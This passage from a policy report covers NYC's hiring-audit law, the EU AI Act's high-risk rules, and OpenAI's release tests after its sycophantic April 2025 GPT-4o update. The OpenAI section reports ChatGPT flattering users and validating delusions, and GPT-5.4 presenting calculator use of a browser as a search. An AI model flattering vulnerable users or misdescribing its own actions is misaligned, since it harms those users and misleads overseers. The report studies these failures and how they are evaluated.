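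The rules leave auditors a great deal of freedom, so better auditors wouldn't have solved all of this. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can even leave out certain periods of historical data if they disclose this in the report. The auditors Groves and her colleagues interviewed struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. An auditor who insists on seeing the employer's own records, broken down by job, could easily lose the work to one who accepts a spreadsheet from the vendor.

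### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly deals with consumer complaints and workers' rights. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the job. She said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue to put education first.

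A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Austin's school district caught Waymo's cars passing its buses because it had a camera on every bus, but a rejected applicant in New York doesn't know whether software ranked her, how much weight the employer gave the ranking or whether an audit exists. She therefore has little evidence to base a complaint on, even if the employer has broken the law.

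In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the agency had missed. An employer could still argue that its tool was outside the definition, but the gap suggests that the agency could have found more by checking more carefully, without any new powers.

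The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the agency agreed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff than his predecessor, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *A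 Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

As of early December 2026, however, the city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144. Levine's best-known work so far concerns prices and subscriptions, and investigators will have to divide their time between those and hiring tools.

### Why an employer might keep an audit private

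Publishing a bad result can be riskier than publishing nothing. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use it to open an investigation. The law doesn't protect employers from either. An employer with a good ratio can still lose a lawsuit.

The penalty for not publishing an audit is small in comparison. At the maximum rate, one continuing violation costs $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that amount, its expected cost is about $5,500. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to take that risk. Publishing may have become slightly less risky since 2025, when an executive order called into question the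 federal government's use of statistical disparities to prove discrimination, but applicants can still sue.

There is some direct evidence that employers think this way. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors told Groves and her colleagues about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many and possibly most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and removed it before the students began their search. It didn't reply when the researchers asked why, though the reason may have been that it stopped using the tool in New York. If employers tend to withhold bad results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

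An unpublished audit can still be useful, because an employer that learns its tool rejects too many Black applicants can adjust the cut-off or change vendors. But the law doesn't require it to, and a manager who expects a bad result has a good reason not to commission the audit. Waymo's regulators, by contrast, could keep its cars off freeways until the company had dealt with the problem.

### What defenders can point to

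Wright and his colleagues criticize the law but think it is achieving some "first steps". They think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had decided not to use its tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the human recruiters who would screen them instead can also be biased, and nobody audits them.

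The law has also created a market for audits. Gerchick and her colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to carry out the required tests. Automation should make the audits cheaper, which would especially help small employers. The law requires so little that the minimum audit is a calculation a program can do once somebody has supplied the data. Finding out how the employer uses the scores is the expensive part, and the law doesn't require it.

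Some vendors have commissioned and published audits although the law doesn't require them to, presumably because their customers ask for audits. It is harder to tell whether vendors have made their tools fairer. When Gerchick and her colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or because the auditor had used different data. A version number in each report would have helped them distinguish the two.

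Another defence is that a first law has to start with a simple measure. The impact ratio is easy to calculate, employment lawyers already know it, and every auditor is supposed to calculate it in the same way. Even so, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the group with the highest selection rate is the denominator. Outsiders could discover these problems because the reports were published. Hospitals that test their sepsis alerts usually publish nothing, so outsiders can't check their calculations.

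Researchers have proposed several ways to fix the law. Wright and his colleagues would base coverage on what a tool does, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and her colleagues would require employers to submit every audit to the agency, which would keep them all on one public page. Illinois has taken a more direct approach by amending its Human Rights Act. The amendments, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

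New York could also set a minimum impact ratio, so that a bad audit result would have consequences. But a fixed minimum of 0.8 would be unfair to small employers, because the employer with 40 men and 40 women would fall below it by chance in about three years out of ten. A better rule might require an employer with a low ratio to investigate the disparity, and to stop using the tool if the employer could neither explain nor reduce it. The city would then need staff who could judge the explanations.

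## The European Union's rules for high-risk uses

New York City's law covers a hiring tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, instead ties a company's duties to the use for which it sells a system. A vendor of software that ranks job applicants will have to test and document the software and monitor it after the sale, and the employers that buy it will have duties too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules, and those for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027.

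### How the intended purpose determines the duties

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an advertisement can help make a system high-risk.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, which covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside check before sale. A sepsis alert would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. A refund chatbot falls under neither, so its vendor mainly has to make sure customers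 know they are talking to a machine.

Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Systems for minor tasks, such as converting CVs into a common format, can be exempt, but a vendor that relies on this exemption must write down its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people, for instance by predicting how well they will work, do not qualify. Software that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk even if the employer gives the ranking little weight.

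### Following a CV-screening tool through the law

Suppose a vendor in Munich builds a CV-ranking tool on a language model that it rents from another company, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. Only some of the steps the law requires would produce evidence about how the tool works at the supermarket:

| Step | Who is responsible | What they have to produce | Evidence from the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
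| Classification | Vendor | A description of the intended purpose | None |
| Risk management and testing | Vendor | Results that meet thresholds set in advance | Test data must suit the intended setting, but a trial with real users is optional |
| Conformity assessment | Vendor | A technical file and a quality management system | None beyond the test results |
| Instructions | Vendor | Accuracy figures, known limits and oversight measures | None |
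| Human oversight | Vendor and employer | A tool that people can overrule, and trained staff | Named staff, but no measure of how many errors they catch |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies | A written account of the local process and its risks | Local facts, but no measurements |
| Post-market monitoring | Vendor, with the employer's help | Performance data throughout the tool's life | Yes |
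| Serious-incident report | Vendor, alerted by the employer | An account of what happened | Yes |

Before selling the tool, the vendor must look for foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a hurried recruiter reading only the top ten CVs. It must also choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, as the shop manager did with the refund chatbot. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the vendor decides what is good enough and must be able to defend its choice.

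The test data must reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the vendor intends the tool to be used. A vendor that describes its tool as suitable for office jobs in Germany can test it on applications for those jobs, but if it advertises the tool for recruitment across Europe, it should also test on applications for warehouse work in Portugal, where many CVs may be a single page with gaps between jobs. A narrower description reduces the testing but also the number of customers, much as a driverless taxi company loses business when it excludes freeways. California approves the limits of a driverless taxi service before it opens, whereas nobody outside the vendor has to approve its description of the tool.

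The vendor's instructions must state how accurate the tool is, what could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Employers must use and monitor the tool according to those instructions. If the vendor told employers to compare selection rates for men and women in each job every three months, the supermarket would in effect have a legal duty to test the tool on its own applicants. But the vendor has little commercial reason to include such a demand, because a rival tool with a shorter manual would be easier to sell.

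The supermarket must also assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and the vendor must design the tool so that those people can understand its limits and overrule it. Course certificates and an override button would largely meet these duties. A better check would be to slip deliberately bad rankings into the recruiters' work and count how many they correct. The Act does not require this, even though overseers make mistakes, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus.

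The supermarket doesn't have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. That duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A publicly owned rail operator would probably have to do the assessment. The operator would describe its hiring process, the people affected, the risks to them and its plan for complaints, and send the results to the national authority. The European Union has now told its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, to write a questionnaire for these assessments, possibly an automated one. The questionnaire will save time, but a manager could complete it without speaking to any recruiters.

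The Omnibus makes it easier for employers to check their tools for bias. European law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and the Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Employers can now use such data too, if they strictly need it to find and correct bias, keep it secure and delete it afterwards. This could matter a great deal, because missing data on race and sex undermined most of New York's published audits. But the new provision expressly does not require employers to check for bias.

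After the sale, the vendor must systematically collect data on how the tool performs. A vendor that hosts the software can see every ranking, but it can't see whom the supermarket interviewed or hired, or how those hires performed, unless the supermarket shares this. The Act allows deployers to supply such data but doesn't require them to do so routinely. They must alert the vendor when they find a risk or a serious incident.

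Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a CV-ranking tool could count as one. The vendor must report it to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if it has already established the cause. But bias in a ranking isn't obvious, so neither the vendor nor the company using the tool will know there is anything to report unless somebody compares selection rates across groups.

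### Who checks the vendor's work

The vendor of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own compliance. It checks its technical file and quality management system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and registers the tool in a European database. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, can need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Providers of these systems can usually avoid needing one by following the official standards in full. Whether AI in a regulated product needs a notified body depends on the law for that product. Many medical devices need one, but the Omnibus makes clear that adding AI to a product doesn't create that need.

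New York requires an outside auditor for one narrow calculation, while the EU requires much broader evidence but lets the vendor assess it. Self-assessment is cheaper, and a vendor knows its product better than a visiting auditor would, but the vendor also has an obvious interest in passing. The main safeguard is that authorities can inspect the file later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Outsiders will at least be able to look up in the database which hiring tools are on the market, which nobody could find out in New York, but they won't find the full test results or which private employers use the tools.

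Much of the Act's wording is general, such as its requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Quality management covers how a company organises and records its work, so that standard is unlikely to specify how many warehouse CVs the Munich vendor should test.

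### Tests on real applicants, and sandboxes

A provider can also try out a high-risk system on real people before selling it, alone or together with a deployer. The vendor would send a plan to the national authority and register the trial, which could last six months and be extended once by another six. Applicants would have to give informed consent and could withdraw at any time, and the supermarket would have to be able to reverse or ignore the tool's recommendations. The Omnibus opened this option to more regulated products.

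These safeguards protect applicants but also limit what the vendor can learn from the trial. People who are nervous about their CVs may be the most likely to refuse to take part, so the tool could look better in the trial than in ordinary use. Some applicants may also feel that they can't refuse an employer they want to work for. The vendor could avoid part of this problem by testing on old applications first, subject to data-protection law, but it wouldn't learn how recruiters react to the rankings that way.

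Companies can get more help from a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan both have agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains that participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the Act, but still have to pay for any damage they cause to others. Small companies take part free of charge, and participants can use the paperwork from the sandbox as evidence that they comply.

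Each of the 27 member states must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had one operating, five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had announced no plans. Still only one was operating in May 2026, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier, so the sources probably differ on what counts as operational.

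Spain's first sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the government announced its end in June 2026. Its main public product has been guidance from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, which published 13 technical guides on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, two introductions and a set of checklists. The guides could help thousands of companies that never took part, but they are not evidence that the 12 systems became safer. A German pilot run by ZEVEDI (2026), a research centre for responsible digitalisation, used two cases mainly to work out what companies want from a sandbox and how to organise one.

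Supporters often cite the UK's sandbox for financial technology. Companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the regulator authorised them about 40% faster. But if the regulator selects promising companies, they would probably attract more investment anyway, and neither figure measures harm to customers. Marcelin is also concerned that companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026) reported that member states had agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The principles are a recommendation, so no country has to follow them.

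### The new timetable

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, sets these dates:

| What applies | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

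The European Union's official case for delay was that the standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules, and companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply before the standards and authorities were in place. A vendor could spend heavily on testing in 2026 and then discover that the standard required different tests. Small vendors would suffer most, since they can't afford to do the work twice.

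However, applicants will spend another 16 months without the new protections, and the extra time may not solve the problem. The Omnibus doesn't postpone the dates again if the standards are still missing, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before vendors of hiring tools need a plan. Vendors could also start testing without a standard, since they don't need one to discover that a tool ranks warehouse workers badly.

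Other critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later starting date doesn't fix this. If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

The exemption for existing tools is harder to defend than the delay itself. If the vendor sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave a flawed design as it is. But many will want to replace an ageing language model within a year or two, and regulators and vendors will probably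 disagree about whether a new model is a significant change.

Colorado repealed a similar 2024 law before it took effect, so there is no evidence from Colorado about whether compulsory assessments by deployers work. The law would have placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and made deployers assess the impact of their systems every year. A supermarket in Denver would have had to assess its own hiring tool, which the EU doesn't require of a supermarket in Munich. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation,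 according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also limits a developer's liability to the uses that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

### When no company knows both the model and the workplace

The AI Act works best when one company designs a system for one purpose, as with an X-ray machine. The Munich vendor's tool involves at least three companies. The model's developer knows how the model was trained and when it will be replaced, but has never seen an application for a warehouse job. The supermarket knows that its best night-shift workers often have odd CVs, but it can't examine the model. The vendor knows a little about both the model and the hiring.

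The Act mostly deals with this by moving information from the developer towards the user. The vendor and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for companies that neglect this duty. But the law leaves the details to the contract, and a small vendor that rents a model on standard terms has little room to negotiate them. It would particularly need advance warning of model changes and access to the old version for long enough to retest its tool.

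Compliance is harder when there is no specialist vendor. Suppose a personnel manager pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose assistant and asks for the best ten. Her company has put a general system to a high-risk use, so the company probably counts as the provider and has all the testing and documentation duties described above. She is unlikely to know this. The European Union now requires the original provider to help the company with technical documentation, a description of known failures, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and most providers would presumably add one.

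There is a reasonable argument for that exception. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't prepare documents for every possible use, and it shouldn't have to support uses it has forbidden. But it may be the only company able to notice that thousands of people are pasting in CVs. If it does notice, it could block the requests or offer a version it has tested for hiring, but the exception gives it no reason to do either.

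The Munich vendor also couldn't realistically test its tool at every customer's workplace. With 2,000 customers and two days of work for each, a single round would take 4,000 working days, or about 18 years for one person, and the vendor would need another round whenever the model changed. It would be more practical for the vendor to write the test once and for each employer to run it. The supermarket could feed in 300 old applications, compare the tool's choices with its recruiters', calculate selection rates for each job and send the vendor the totals, without names or CVs. Recruiters can be biased too, so agreement with them wouldn't prove that the tool is fair, but large disagreements would show where to look. Epic did something comparable when it let hospitals tune its second sepsis tool using data from their own past patients. The Act would allow vendors to put such a test in their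 instructions, and a harmonised standard could make it normal practice.

Supervision can be split in the same way as knowledge. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone supervises that company, while national authorities supervise the employers that use the tool. A national inspector who suspected that the tool ranked applicants unfairly could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have up to four months to agree or explain its refusal.

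## ChatGPT and users in distress: how a company changed its release tests

The EU's AI Act bases a company's testing duties on the purpose of its system, but ChatGPT has no single purpose. People ask it for recipes, code and, increasingly, advice about their lives. OpenAI trains the models and runs the service, so it can see how people use ChatGPT and test each new version for those uses. In April 2025 the company released an update that flattered users and encouraged some of them to make impulsive decisions, although some of its own testers had been uneasy about it. OpenAI has changed its release tests considerably since then.

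### How the April 2025 update passed

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this version, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked helpful alone. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

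Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model, a step they called a "vibe check" | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly attempts at misuse, with some questions about suicide and health | No warning, and no test for sycophancy |
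| A/B test | A small share of users got the new version, and staff compared their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test had good external validity because it involved real customers using the product normally. But it had poor construct validity as a safety test, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI's account and the New York Times's agree that experienced testers had doubts and that OpenAI gave more weight to the user data. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's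 drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that the testers were more worried about tone and style.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

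Restoring the old version didn't solve the whole problem. In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received many puzzling emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the senders believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

In May OpenAI announced new release rules. It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give expert testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. OpenAI also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. It did not say who could block a launch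 or what result would lead them to do so.

### Testing conversations with people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a much larger effort. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers and advised on the approach. OpenAI concentrated on three areas and wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses for each.

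| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers, estimated from live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers on hard cases, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers on hard cases, as graded by software | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

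ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The estimate is uncertain because, as with sepsis alerts, most people whom software flags for a rare condition don't have it. Out of every 100,000 users, a detector that caught 99% of those with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 69 correctly and 1,000 wrongly. A small change in the detector could therefore greatly change the published percentages, as OpenAI acknowledges.

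The improvements in the table are hard to compare because the clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while the other two rows compare it with the GPT-5 of August. The software grades also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Because staff chose the cases partly for the old model's failures, a new model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would appear to have improved.

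The tests were also still changing. In results published in October, the August model gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later, reported 68.8% for the same model. An outsider comparing scores from different documents could easily mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model's safety.

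Clinicians who rated the same answer agreed on whether it was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If they had each approved half of the answers at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Grading software can't settle the cases on which experts disagree. The clinicians worked with OpenAI, so their ratings were not a third-party assessment.

### How many conversations it takes to find a failure

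If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure at all is:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of conversations contain a failure, a tester needs to read about 3 ÷ p random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in distress, and the model handles one in 20 of those badly. Then p is 1 in 20,000, and the tester needs about 60,000 conversations. If the tester can first pick out the conversations with users in distress, p is 1 in 20 and about 60 are enough.

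Picking out the relevant conversations is therefore worth a lot of effort, but it introduces selection bias. Suppose the software finds 80% of them, mostly those where people mention suicide outright, and misses those where people only hint at it. If the model fails in 5% of the conversations found and 20% of those missed, the true failure rate is 8%, but testers will measure only 5%. They can check for this bias by also reading a large random sample of the conversations the software did not select.

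Comparing two versions takes more data than finding one failure. OpenAI would need about 430 relevant conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate in them had doubled from 5% to 10%. If it sampled conversations at random, it would need about 430,000 per version to find that many relevant ones. ChatGPT has more than enough traffic for this, but a small A/B test may not. OpenAI conceded in November 2025 that its A/B measurements of sensitive conversations had "wide error bars". A bigger trial would be more precise but would expose more people in distress to a version that might be worse.

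### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use real conversations without that risk. Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another, which no user receives. Software grades these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new kinds. After the launch, OpenAI grades the new model's real conversations in the same way to check how accurate its forecast was.

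Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so 7 times. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones (5.4%), compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

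The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst was off by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search about 35 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Replaying is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

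Replaying would probably have caught the April 2025 update, because the flattery was common. It is less suited to users in distress, because OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. About 1 in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a model that mishandled 1% of those would fail once in a million messages. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for their real frequency, as in the selection example above. The method also tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't show the effect of a model agreeing with somebody every evening for a month.

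Privacy rules determine whose conversations OpenAI can replay. The researchers automatically removed names and other identifying details, and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, such as a shop's refund chatbot. Someone ashamed of a question may well choose a Temporary Chat, so the sample could miss some of the most sensitive conversations.

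Reading more conversations would reduce this bias but could harm users, who may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think staff are reading. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI explained that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Outside researchers have much less to work with. Williams and colleagues repeated their test on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the results correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use this method to spot a large problem, but the results would be too imprecise to overrule OpenAI about a small one.

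### When the safety of advice depends on who asks

A test with realistic questions can still misjudge the answers if the grader knows nothing about the person asking. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safe for Whom?* by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated the same answers twice, once without the user's profile and once with it, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

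| User's vulnerability | Judge doesn't know the user | Judge knows the user, money questions | Judge knows the user, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | about 5 | about 5 | about 4 |
| High | about 5 | about 3 | about 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Advice to invest spare cash slowly might suit someone with $85,000 in savings but harm someone who is behind on rent.

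Users could help by saying more about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five facts to each question. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the ratings from a judge who didn't know the user. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the facts professionals thought most relevant or the ones ordinary users thought they would mention, since the two lists were nearly the same.

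The size of the gap is doubtful. Nobody checked the AI judge's ratings against those of human experts. The judge's instructions also allowed it to rate an answer a point lower than the scoring rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and a point higher if the user was not. As much as half of the two-point drop could come from these instructions. The pattern held for all three models, but this doesn't remove the doubt because the same judge rated them all. Still, the safety of medical or financial advice very likely depends on the patient or client.

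Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on an October 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A plan for gradually stopping a drug might look careful to a grader who didn't know why the patient took it.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and a California law

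The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the teenager's case and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

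Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out new models without enough safety testing and deliberately used sycophancy to make users dependent. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

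In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It probably applies to ChatGPT, because it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts only those limited to tasks such as customer service. Companies must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Injured users can sue. The law doesn't require companies to test a model before releasing it.

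These pressures can explain only part of the change at OpenAI, because some of it came first. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and announced its new release rules months before the first of these lawsuits. When it launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it was already working on better tests for mental distress. The lawsuits and the federal inquiry didn't start that work, though they may have sped it up or persuaded OpenAI to publish the results. OpenAI first published separate tests for users under 18 in August 2026, two months after Florida sued, but it had written special rules for teenagers before that.

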